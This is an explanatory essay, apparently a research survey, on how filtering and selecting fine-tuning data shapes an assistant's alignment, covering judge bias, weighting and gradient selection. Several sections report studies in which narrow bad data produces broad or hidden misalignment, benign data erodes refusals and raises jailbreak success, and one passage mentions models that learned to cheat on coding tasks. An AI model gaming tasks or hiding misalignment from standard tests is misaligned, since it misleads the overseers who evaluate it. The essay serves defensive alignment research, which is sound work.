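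Because the ratio of pass rates is a property of the judge, a quality filter applies the judge's standard, instead of the demonstrators', to whatever responses the pool contains. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on filtered examples maximises a lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective, with the filter in effect supplying the reward. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a model trained this way learns to imitate a distribution in which each response's original frequency is multiplied by its reward. Training therefore gives a response that the judge wrongly passes the same weight as one that it rightly passes.

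Filtering can also link traits that were unrelated in the unfiltered pool, a problem that Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (1995) describe in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*. Suppose half of the responses are thorough, half are cautious, and the two traits are independent. If the judge rejects only responses with neither trait, then every remaining response that isn't thorough is cautious, compared with half of the thorough ones. A model could learn from this set that thorough work goes with less caution, which nobody demonstrated or intended.

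The judge's influence grows if a developer repeatedly filters a model's own output and retrains on what passes. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse this for linear regression, where the model estimates a set of coefficients and a verifier accepts data points that lie close enough to the verifier's own estimate. They prove that the retrained model can converge to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the end point. Early rounds can still bring the model closer to the true coefficients, because filtering removes noise, but with a biased verifier these gains level off or reverse. They observed a similar pattern when they trained a model to generate handwritten digits. Quality improved rapidly and then levelled off with a strong verifier, but plateaued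 early or declined with weaker ones.

In a simple case, an assistant copies the rates in its training data, and a judge passes bad responses twice as often as good ones. By the odds formula, each round then halves the odds that a response is good, so a pool that starts at 40% good falls to 25%, then 14%, then 8%.

### What outside data can repair

The developer often has some data that the filter never touched, such as logs of the emails that customers send. Bareinboim and colleagues show that these can restore the original rule if they include a variable c that makes y independent of I once x is also known:

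P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, I = 1) · P(c | x),

where the sum runs over the values of c. The filtered set supplies the first factor and the unfiltered data supply the second.

In the example with two kinds of firm, c is the type of firm. Suppose the filter keeps all the sales firms' transcripts and one in ten of the law firms'. The demonstrators then comply with 89% of the remaining requests for the client list. If the company knows which kind of firm each transcript came from, it can still calculate the compliance rates, 90% for sales firms and 47% for law firms. Its unfiltered logs, which don't need to contain responses, show that 84% of such requests come from sales firms. The formula gives 0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 47%, or about 83%, which is the rate in the pool. But if the filter had dropped every law firm transcript, the company would not have the 47% figure.

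For a quality filter, the judge's score can serve as c, because a transcript's score determines its chance of passing. The developer has to store the scores of all transcripts, including those that fail, and let through a small random share of the low-scoring ones. With a strict cut-off at 8 out of 10, no examples with lower scores remain, so the formula can't be applied.

These repairs recover what the demonstrators did, but not whether the demonstrators or the judge came closer to the intended behaviour. To find that out, the developer needs some transcripts that cover the situations that matter in deployment, labelled by people who know the intended behaviour.

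### Ten thousand transcripts

The following example is idealised. It treats every response as either good or bad and assumes the model copies the rates in its training data exactly, however few examples there are. It also ignores any habits the model acquired in pretraining.

A developer has 9,000 chat transcripts, 80% of which show the intended behaviour, and 1,000 tool transcripts, 40% of which do. The judge is accurate on chat but cannot tell good tool transcripts from bad ones.

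| Transcripts | In the pool | Pass rate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, good | 7,200 | 90% | 6,480 |
| Chat, bad | 1,800 | 10% | 180 |
| Tools, good | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| Tools, bad | 600 | 30% | 180 |
| All | 10,000 | | 6,960 |

The filter raises the share of good transcripts from 76% to 94.8%, but nearly all of the improvement is in chat, which goes from 80% to 97.3% good. The tool transcripts are still only 40% good, because the judge keeps good and bad ones at the same rate. Their share of the data also falls from 10% to 4.3%, which makes the training data less like deployment.

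In deployment, 30% of tasks are chat and 70% need tools. If the assistant copies the rate of good responses in each situation, it behaves as intended on

0.3 × 97.3% + 0.7 × 40% = 57.2%

of tasks, compared with 52% if the developer had used the whole pool. If the judge were as accurate on tools as on chat, the tool transcripts that passed would be 85.7% good and the assistant would reach 89.2%. So the developer loses 32 points because the judge's accuracy on chat does not extend to tools.

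Even if the judge were equally accurate on chat and tool use, a smaller share of the responses it kept would be good for tool use than for chat. In the pool, the odds of a good response are six times as high in chat as with tools. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that selection doesn't change an odds ratio when it depends only on the outcome, which here is whether the response is good, so the ratio would stay at six under such a judge. Under the judge in the table, it grows to 54.

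Pass rates also determine the result in *Beyond Model Collapse* by Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), who study classifiers trained on filtered synthetic labels. They prove that, with unlimited data, accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% depending on whether the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

1 / (1 + pass rate of wrong labels / pass rate of correct labels).

This threshold is where correct labels become the majority after filtering. Applying it to each situation separately goes beyond the theorem, but gives 90% for chat and 50% for tools. Since 60% of the tool transcripts are bad, an assistant that always gave the majority response would get every chat task right and every tool task wrong. It would behave as intended on 30% of deployment tasks, with or without the filter.

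A judge that cannot recognise good tool use at all is an extreme case, but real judges do have trouble with it. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentJudgeBench* that on hard tool tasks without a reference answer, six judges of very different sizes all reached 77–82% agreement with a programmatic score. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), language-model judges were good at noticing when a web agent was repeating itself but poor at noticing unintended side effects, which matter more for alignment. Choosing a stronger model as the judge may not help. When Feng and colleagues filtered news summaries written by Llama 2, selection by a Llama 3 model that wrote better summaries did about as well as random selection, while Llama 2 improved by selecting from its own output.

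The developer cannot find the problem by looking at the judge's verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the true share of good responses by measuring the judge's accuracy on a small set that people have labelled:

share good = (pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Here q₁ is the share of good responses that the judge passes and q₀ is the share of bad ones that it rejects. For chat, the pass rate is 74% and both accuracies are 90%, so the formula correctly gives 80%. For tools, q₁ is 30% and q₀ is 70%, so the denominator is zero and we can't use this judge's verdicts to estimate how many of the tool transcripts are good, however many we collect. If the developer reused the accuracies measured on chat, the formula would give 25% when the truth is 40%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing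 a calibration for a different model requires the judge's accuracy to stay the same. Reusing it for a different kind of task requires this too, and the developer can check whether the accuracy has changed only by having people label some tool transcripts.

### How the learner generalises

Zadrozny calls a learner local if, given enough data, its output depends only on P(y | x), the probability of each output given the input, and global if it also depends on how common each input is. She tested several methods on a standard dataset about adults, making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training sample. As the biased sample grew, the harm from the bias shrank for logistic regression, a local method, but the error rate rose for naive Bayes, a global one. Decision trees performed well despite the bias, even though her analysis had classed them as global, so theory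 may not be enough to predict how a given learner will respond.

An extreme global learner would ignore the situation and behave as intended at the overall rate in its training set. The next table compares it with the learner that copies the rate in each situation. The developer could also match the deployment mix by keeping all 1,000 tool transcripts and a random 429 of the chat transcripts. The last row uses a different judge, which passes 20% of good tool transcripts and 40% of bad ones, perhaps because it wrongly scores caution as unhelpfulness.

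| Training set | Good overall | Good on tools | Deployment, learner copies each situation | Deployment, learner ignores the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 76% | 40% | 52% | 76% |
| Matched to the deployment mix | 52% | 40% | 52% | 52% |
| Quality filter | 94.8% | 40% | 57.2% | 94.8% |
| Quality filter, judge equally accurate on tools | 96.6% | 85.7% | 89.2% | 96.6% |
| Quality filter, judge favours bad tool transcripts | 94.0% | 25% | 46.7% | 94.0% |

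With the original judge, the quality filter beats the matched set by 5 points for the first learner and 43 for the second. The second learner ignores the situation, so it carries the good conduct from chat over to tools and benefits from a set of almost entirely good chat. It does worse on the matched set than on the whole pool, because matching the deployment mix gives more weight to the tool transcripts, most of which are bad.

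With the judge in the last row, the better filter depends on the learner. The learner that copies each situation does better with the matched set (52%) than with the quality filter (46.7%), while the learner that ignores the situation does far better with the quality filter. A developer therefore cannot rank the two filters without some idea of how far behaviour learned in chat will carry over to tool use.

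Fine-tuned language models probably fall between these extremes. Anthropic found its chat-based alignment data insufficient for agentic settings, which suggests that the carry-over is incomplete, but a model trained on a few hundred tool transcripts must also draw on what it learned elsewhere. We can represent this by making the assistant's rate in each situation a weighted average of the rate for that situation and the overall rate. With the judge in the last row, the quality filter overtakes the matched set once the overall rate's weight reaches about 11%. A little carry-over from chat would then favour the quality filter, although the assistant would still fail on most tool tasks.

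## Choosing data for quality, and what gets past the filter

In the example of ten thousand transcripts, we assumed the judge's pass rates. A real developer chooses a score and a cut-off, and may never learn the pass rates. Most published scores are designed and tested for making a model more capable with fewer examples. A model can improve on those tests and still become less honest or less willing to refuse. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that examples that look faultless individually can leave a model with faults, or even cause them.

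### How quality is scored

The idea that a few good examples are enough for fine-tuning became popular in 2023. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 hand-picked examples, and it outperformed models trained on far more data. They proposed that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, so fine-tuning mostly teaches it what a good answer looks like. Selecting examples by hand is slow, so AlpaGasus, from the same year, used a commercial language model to grade them instead.

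*T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) compares several later scoring methods. DEITA trains two models on labels from ChatGPT, one to score the complexity of the instruction and one to score the quality of the response, and also favours variety. DS² has a commercial model rate each example, then corrects for likely errors in the ratings. A much simpler method keeps the examples with the longest responses.

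Another family of scores measures difficulty. These scores compare how well a model predicts the response with and without the instruction:

difficulty = exp(−(1/T) Σ Δₜ),

where T is the number of tokens in the response and Δₜ is the amount by which the instruction raises the log-probability of token t. A low score means that the instruction made the response much easier to predict, so the model has little to learn from it. Developers keep the examples with the highest scores below 1, and discard those at 1 or above, where the instruction didn't help at all. The score is cheap because even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, can compute it.

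Fu and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the score. If the instruction raises the log-probability of every token by only 0.01, the score is 0.99, which is close to the maximum even though the instruction barely affects the response. The score is also sensitive to small changes in wording. For one example, which asked for the average of four numbers, it dropped sharply when they replaced "average" with "mean". Their method, T-SHIRT, counts only the tokens that the instruction affects most. It also adds small random changes to each example and gives priority to those whose scores stay high and steady.

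None of this measures whether the response is right. "I have paid the invoice" and "I have not paid the invoice, because the bank details changed" might well get similar difficulty scores.

Fu and colleagues used each method to choose 5% of a dataset of 52,000 examples with GPT-4 responses, then fine-tuned two models on each selection. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Training examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
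|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 | 42.2 | 52.5 |
| Random 5% | 43.0 | 49.7 |
| Longest responses | 46.8 | 56.9 |
| DEITA | 45.6 | 56.0 |
| DS² | 45.5 | 55.9 |
| Difficulty | 46.9 | 56.8 |
| T-SHIRT | 47.7 | 57.5 |

Selecting the longest responses beat both methods that rely on a commercial model's ratings. But the average scores depend heavily on one benchmark. For Qwen, about 90% of the gap between the random set and the longest responses comes from grade-school mathematics, where long worked solutions presumably help. DEITA's selection did slightly worse than the random one for both models on TruthfulQA, the only one of the eight benchmarks that bears on honesty. None of the benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests or behaves well with tools.

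*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) scores an example's helpfulness by showing it to a model as a demonstration and measuring how much the difficulty of related tasks falls. Difficult examples were not reliably helpful by this measure. On one dataset, the most difficult tenth of the examples and the most helpful tenth shared only 10.1% of their members, about what two unrelated rankings would produce. Across all examples, the correlation between difficulty and helpfulness was positive but moderate, at 0.39 on that dataset and 0.26 on another, although the paper's abstract calls it negative.

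Even so, Llama models trained on a tenth of that dataset did about equally well whether Han and Huang chose the examples by difficulty or by their own method. A judge preferred both to a model trained on the full dataset. If selecting by two different scores can yield such different examples but similar results, the developer can infer little from a good benchmark result about which behaviours the chosen examples demonstrate.

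### Seven hundred examples of refusal

A score can also target one behaviour. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether it would refuse a request. In models that often complied with harmful requests, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues scored each training example by the size of this fall and kept the 700 examples with the largest falls.

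They chose from about 40,000 examples in WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests, some direct and some disguised. For comparison, they also trained on the whole pool, a subset chosen by keyword rules, and a subset chosen by LlamaGuard, a model that classifies unsafe content. The table shows attack success rates (the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer) for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

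| Safety examples used | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Whole pool, 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Keyword rules, 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| LlamaGuard, 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Largest fall, 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Fine-tuning on the 700 examples removed most of the harmful answers and reduced the models' reasoning ability less than fine-tuning on the whole pool did. Yin and colleagues call the resulting models comparable in safety to the others, but the small set gave the worst result of the four in three of the columns. They also didn't compare it with 700 random examples, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from choosing examples by score.

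The study tested only a mild shift. WildJailbreak supplied both the training pool and one of the tests. JailbreakBench comes from a different source, but it also consists of harmful requests typed into a chat. Neither test resembles handling a mailbox in which nobody has asked for anything harmful and the assistant has to notice that an invoice looks wrong.

This score also differs from most quality filters because it depends on how the model reacts to a request, not on the response in the training example. It therefore filters situations, so it can concentrate good refusals where the model is weakest but can't remove bad ones.

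### When every example is harmless

Suppose the company fine-tunes a finished assistant on a hundred ordinary mailbox transcripts, all of them correct. Any judge would pass them, but they could still make the assistant more willing to help with something harmful. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that as few as ten examples could compromise a model's safety training, and that benign data could weaken it too. To find the benign examples that do the most damage, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) ranked them by how similar their gradients (the changes that training on each example would make to the model's parameters) were to those of harmful examples.

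In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) selected examples by gradient size alone. The gradient tends to be large when the response in the data is far from what the model would have written. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, a benign dataset. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the examples that had the largest gradients, to 12.7% with random examples, and to 5.8% with examples whose gradients were near the median.

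The damaging examples were typically short-answer tasks such as classification, where the dataset's answer is shorter than the one the aligned model would have written. Bach and colleagues suggest that training on these examples undoes some of the changes alignment made. In support, they found that the resulting models' outputs were closer to the pretrained model's.

They then trained on four datasets in a row and averaged the attack success rate over the stages. The rate was 36.7% with all the data, 31.1% with a random 20% of it, and 10.2% with the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest to the median, so using less data accounts for little of the improvement. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients lowered the rate further, to 8.4%, but the model learned the tasks slightly less well.

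This filter is meant for task data and could backfire on alignment data. If the assistant would normally pay a suspicious invoice, a transcript in which it stops to ask is very different from what it would have written. Such a transcript probably has a large gradient, and the filter would drop it because it teaches something new.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that selection reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on sets of 100 examples from Alpaca, another benign dataset. Some sets were random, while others contained the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety according to two earlier methods, the first from He and colleagues. The table gives attack success rates for the released model and for two versions with extra safety training.

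| Model | Before | 100 random | 100 least conflicting, first method | 100 least conflicting, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Selection helped in five of the six comparisons, but more than half of the harmful requests still succeeded in all six. The results look much worse than those of Bach and colleagues, partly because the two groups trained differently. Guo and colleagues updated every parameter in these comparisons, while Bach and colleagues used LoRA for their four-dataset test, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA on the released model, only 2.4% of harmful requests succeeded after training on 100 examples, but 44.8% did after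 5,000. The training method and the amount of data may matter as much as which examples the developer picks.

The damage was easy to repair. Ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0% after training on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Even without more training, making the model begin its answer with "I'm sorry" cut the rate by more than half in one version and to about 2% in another. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still detects harmful requests, but fine-tuning disrupts the last step, which turns detection into refusal. The sudden fall that Yin and colleagues observed at the end of the reasoning fits this account. Since ten refusals can repair one model, any 700 might have repaired theirs, which makes the missing random comparison in their study more important.

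A quality filter misses this kind of damage because it compares each response with the request that prompted it. The mailbox transcripts contain no harmful requests, so they don't show how to handle them. How the assistant handles such requests after training depends on how it generalises.

Human ratings of quality don't solve the problem either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) paired chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site with either their highest-voted or their lowest-voted answers. Training on either dataset made models misbehave on a broad range of other questions, although the lowest-voted answers had a stronger effect.

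### One bad context in a clean dataset

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model learns misconduct in one narrow area and then misbehaves in many others. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Diluting the bad examples with good ones fixes this on standard tests, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model can still misbehave when prompts resemble the bad examples.

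In their first experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others were normal. With 20% fish recipes in the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions, but it gave some when they gave the same questions a maritime setting. When a user asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% of answers were misaligned, and when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% were. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, so that test did not reveal the misalignment.

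The second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. Dubiński and colleagues asked eight general questions, both plainly and with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. On the plain questions, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. Under the coding-style prompt, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when insecure code made up 20% of the data, and 25.0% when it made up 90%. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% therefore reduced misaligned answers under that prompt by only about a tenth. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern at higher rates, with 31.2% misaligned under the coding-style prompt at 20% insecure code and 43.3% at 90%. For some questions, adding clean data made misaligned answers more frequent.

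A plausible explanation is that clean chat teaches the model where to behave well without changing what it does elsewhere. If all the training examples are insecure code, "behave badly" and "behave badly in code" fit them equally well. Adding clean chat rules out the first rule but not the second, which still fits every example however much clean chat the developer adds. The learner described above, which copies the rate in each situation, would behave this way.

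A high share of clean data can also hide the fault from the developer. Suppose an assistant has a misalignment rate of 0.4% on ordinary prompts and 22.3% on prompts that resemble code. If only 1% of the test prompts resemble code, the measured rate will be about 0.6%. If 70% of the tasks in deployment resemble code, as tool calls arguably do, the rate in deployment will be 15.7%.

A quality filter can create such a dataset. Only about 5% of the transcripts it kept from the ten thousand were bad, but most of the tool transcripts it kept were. Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment even when insecure code made up 5% of the data. Their mixtures were more sharply divided, however, because all the insecure-code examples were bad. Some good examples of code would probably have weakened the association. A developer should therefore measure the share of good responses separately in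 each context, and add good examples where that share is low.

Training on clean data afterwards worked much better than mixing it in. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models fine-tuned only on insecure code and trained them on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Under the coding-style prompt, 0.41% of the answers were then misaligned, about ten times the rate on plain questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The tenfold ratio is uncertain because 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400 (100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three training runs). The order of training may matter because a mixture keeps reinforcing the bad behaviour until training ends.

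Dubiński and colleagues also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts to make the bad response seem acceptable or expected. Developers hope that the model then won't misbehave when the instruction is absent. The researchers first tried a related dataset, in which users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 models trained on it looked aligned on standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose.

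Another test used training data that hinted at Hitler's biography, with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without the instruction, models trained this way almost never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without this inoculation did so 31% of the time. When tested with the instruction, the inoculated models nearly always claimed to be Hitler. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character, so even an instruction with the opposite meaning could trigger the behaviour.

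Inoculation worked better when a model learned from responses it had written itself. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the original instruction when trained on its own responses, and 21.6% when trained on another model's. Under harmless variants of the instruction, the GPT-4.1 trained on its own responses gave no misaligned answers. Training on a model's own responses didn't help every model tested, however.

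### Traits that a content filter misses

A careful reviewer could have found the insecure code and the poisonous recipes, but sometimes the text contains nothing for a reviewer to find. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a "student" model trained on a "teacher" model's outputs can pick up the teacher's traits even when those outputs are unrelated to the traits, an effect they call subliminal learning (recounted by Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, 2026). A student trained on number sequences written by an owl-loving teacher came to prefer owls. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers or code became misaligned, although the researchers had filtered the data to remove signs of misalignment.

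Askin and colleagues tested whether filtering reduces misalignment in distillation, in which a student learns to match a teacher's probabilities. They made teachers misaligned in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and started each student from the aligned model that its teacher came from. The student wrote responses to harmless prompts, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each token. In the filtered version, a judge removed responses that scored poorly for alignment or coherence, leaving 80–85%. After training, Llama students gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time with the filter and 39.3% without it. The difference was also less than one percentage point for the Qwen and OLMo students.

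The misalignment came from the teacher's probabilities, but the filter examined only the student's text. Another of their experiments is more relevant to developers who curate ordinary fine-tuning data. In it, the student learned to imitate the teacher's written answers to harmless prompts, after the judge had removed suspect answers. Llama students still reached an average misalignment rate of 29.8%, compared with 52.1% for their teachers. By the odds formula above, a judge that can't detect a trait does nothing to remove it.

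The choice of data affected how much misalignment the students picked up. On a smaller set of tests, the original Llama model had a misalignment rate of 6.7%. Students that imitated answers to general questions reached 57.6%, while those that imitated solutions to mathematics problems reached 25.6%, despite having about six times as many examples. Askin and colleagues describe the data as a gate that controls how much misalignment passes through, while the teacher determines where it shows up.

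Many fine-tuning datasets now contain responses written by models, including the one Fu and colleagues used. A developer who uses such data should test the model that wrote it as well as check the text. The danger is probably greatest when that model and the one being fine-tuned started from the same model, as they did in these experiments.

### Small and artificial set-ups

Dubiński and colleagues describe their own set-up as "small-scale and artificial". Developers don't knowingly put thousands of insecure programs into their training data, and real mistakes are unlikely to make up all the data in one context. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are well behind the best models of late 2026, and the other experiments in this section mostly used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Answering questions about making money quickly is also very different from managing a mailbox.

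Mixing in clean data greatly lowers misalignment on ordinary prompts, and usually lowers it somewhat on prompts that resemble the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues accept that the remedies they tested may be worth using, as long as developers don't take a clean result on standard tests as proof of alignment. Askin and colleagues report more encouraging results for repair by pairing misaligned students with an aligned teacher. Misalignment fell close to its original level, even on the kind of task where the students had first learned to misbehave.

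Bad examples get into real datasets, by accident or because someone planted them, and good examples nearly always outnumber them. Anthropic's researchers have seen a similar split outside toy datasets, in models that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then behaved well only in chat. Even the 0.41% rate that remained after 10,000 clean examples is about one bad answer in 240. That would be far too many for an assistant that makes payments, although nobody has measured whether the same rate would apply there.

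## Choosing data for relevance

In the example of ten thousand transcripts, the quality filter kept 6,960, and only 300 of those involve tools, whereas 70% of deployment tasks do. A developer can correct the imbalance by giving the tool transcripts more weight, by picking the examples that most improve the model on a few deployment tasks, or by choosing a set that resembles deployment as a whole. These methods need different information about deployment, and most published tests of them measure skill at a task rather than alignment.

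### Weighting by a ratio of probabilities

Fine-tuning minimises an average loss, where the loss ℓ(x, y) is high if the model gives response y a low probability in situation x. The developer wants a low average in deployment but has only training examples. Multiplying and dividing by the training probability P(x, y) connects the two:

Σ P\*(x, y) · ℓ(x, y) = Σ P(x, y) · w(x, y) · ℓ(x, y), where w(x, y) = P\*(x, y) / P(x, y).

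Here P\*(x, y) is the distribution of deployment inputs x and intended responses y. If the developer multiplies each training example's loss by its importance weight w, the expected average loss over the training data equals the average loss in deployment. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes many applications of this idea.

The derivation breaks down wherever P is zero and P\* is not, so weighting needs overlap. If the demonstrated rule is already the intended one, the responses cancel and the weight becomes P\*(x) / P(x). The developer then only needs to know how common each kind of situation is in the two settings. For the email assistant, the weights are

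tools: 0.70 / (300 / 6,960) ≈ 16.2

chat: 0.30 / (6,660 / 6,960) ≈ 0.31.

One tool transcript now counts as much as 52 chat transcripts, so the result depends heavily on a few hundred examples. The effective sample size measures this:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 6,960² / (300 × 16.24² + 6,660 × 0.3135²) ≈ 607.

The weighted set has an effective sample size of 607, meaning that an average over it is roughly as noisy as an average over 607 examples drawn directly from deployment. With 30 tool transcripts instead of 300, the effective sample size would be 61. With no tool transcripts, weighting would not help, because it can only change how much the chat transcripts count. *A Unified View of Double-Weighting for Marginal Distribution Shift* (Segovia-Martín et al., 2025) reports weighting methods with a much larger effective sample size than earlier ones.

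A cruder remedy is to cap the weights. A cap of 5 raises the effective sample size to about 1,579, but tools then make up only 42% of the weighted data instead of 70%. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses a cap for the same reason, although its weights correct for the model's drift from its starting point rather than for deployment shift. Weights also correct only for recorded differences, a limitation that Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael analyse in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026).

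Weighting matters most when a model can't fit each situation separately. Suppose every transcript is good, and the right response to an instruction is to comply at once in chat but check first when tools are involved. Without weights, a very simple model that can learn only one of these habits would learn to comply at once, which is right for 30% of deployment tasks. Weighting would make it learn to check first instead, which is right for 70%. A large language model can distinguish the two situations, so it may gain much less from weighting.

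### Weighting preference data

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For each response it computes

r(x, y) = β · log(probability under the current model / probability under a frozen reference model),

where β is a constant. The loss falls as r for the preferred response rises above r for the other. Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, multiply this loss by a weight for the whole example, meaning the prompt, both responses and the preference label. The developer doesn't have to say which of these has changed.

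Nobody can count how often a whole conversation occurs, so the method estimates the ratio from the model's outputs. The developer supplies a small validation set of preference examples from deployment. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Run the current model on some training examples and some validation examples.
2. Reduce each example to its loss, or to its two values of r.
3. Estimate how much more common each training example's numbers are in the validation set than in the training set.
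4. Update the model, using these ratios as weights.

The weights change as the model learns because training a good model requires good weights, and estimating good weights requires a good model. Fang, Lu and colleagues identified this circular dependency in 2020 in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*.

Lodkaew and colleagues simulated three shifts. In the first, the training data mixed harmful and harmless responses, all of them helpful, and the test data contained only harmless ones. In the second, the training labels reflected American and Indian cultural preferences, and the test used only Indian ones. In the third, the training data mixed science-fiction and science prompts, and the test used only science prompts. Overall, the win rate (the share of comparisons that the model's response wins) was about 4% better than with ordinary DPO. The gain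 was smaller for the cultural labels, and performance fell as the shift became more severe.

This study measured performance under a shift, but the researchers constructed that shift, and only the harmlessness experiment directly concerns safety. None of the experiments involved tools. Every training set also contained some examples of the kind the test required. For the hospital that forbids sharing a manager's calendar, the equivalent is a pool that already includes some refusals.

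A developer without a validation set could instead prepare for a range of possible deployments. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) trains against the worst case within three chosen distances of the training data, one each for changes in the mix of groups, the prompts and the preferences. The developer still has to choose these distances, which amounts to guessing how far deployment might differ.

### Selecting by gradients

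Importance weighting asks how common an example is in deployment. Gradient-based selection asks how much training on the example would help there. If one training step on example z has learning rate η, it changes the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z). To a first approximation, the loss on a target example z′ then changes by

−η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′).

An example therefore helps if its gradient points in a similar direction to the target's. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, turned this into a selection method that later studies often use for comparison:

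1. Train on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, using LoRA, and save the model after each pass.
2. For each saved model, compute the update that every example in the pool would cause, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Average the gradients of the target examples within each subtask.
4. Measure the cosine similarity between each pool example and each subtask, and add up the results across the saved models.
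5. Score each pool example by its best subtask, and train on the top 5%.

Cosine similarity ignores the size of a gradient. Longer responses tend to have smaller gradients, so the plain product above would favour short examples.

The developer needs a few target examples with good responses, but doesn't need to know how common each task is. Xia and colleagues used between 9 and 285 target examples to select 5% of a pool of about 270,000. Models trained on that 5% often did better than models trained on the whole pool in tests of knowledge, reasoning and multilingual reading, though none of these tests measured alignment.

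The method doesn't require the selected examples to look like the target. A chat transcript in which the assistant double-checks a figure might be useful for checking invoices, but a filter for examples with tools would miss it. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) supports using gradients. It finds that when gradients represent the data, the distance between a selected set and the target examples strongly predicts performance. But the approximation covers only one training step, and *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, reports that one-step scores become less effective as training goes on. *LESSER* (2026) reduces the computation by using gradients from the model's output layer alone. On Llama 2 7B, it nearly matched LESS on grade-school mathematics and a general knowledge test.

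### Limiting what else changes

LESS scores examples only against the target, so it may select some that damage behaviour elsewhere. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) adds reference prompts, on which the model should keep responding as before. It measures drift as the average KL divergence between the original and new models' responses to these prompts, which is zero if nothing has changed. For a small parameter change Δ, the drift is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly each direction of change affects the responses.

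With g for the gradient of the target loss, the ideal update solves

maximise −gᵀΔ, subject to ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ρ and ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε.

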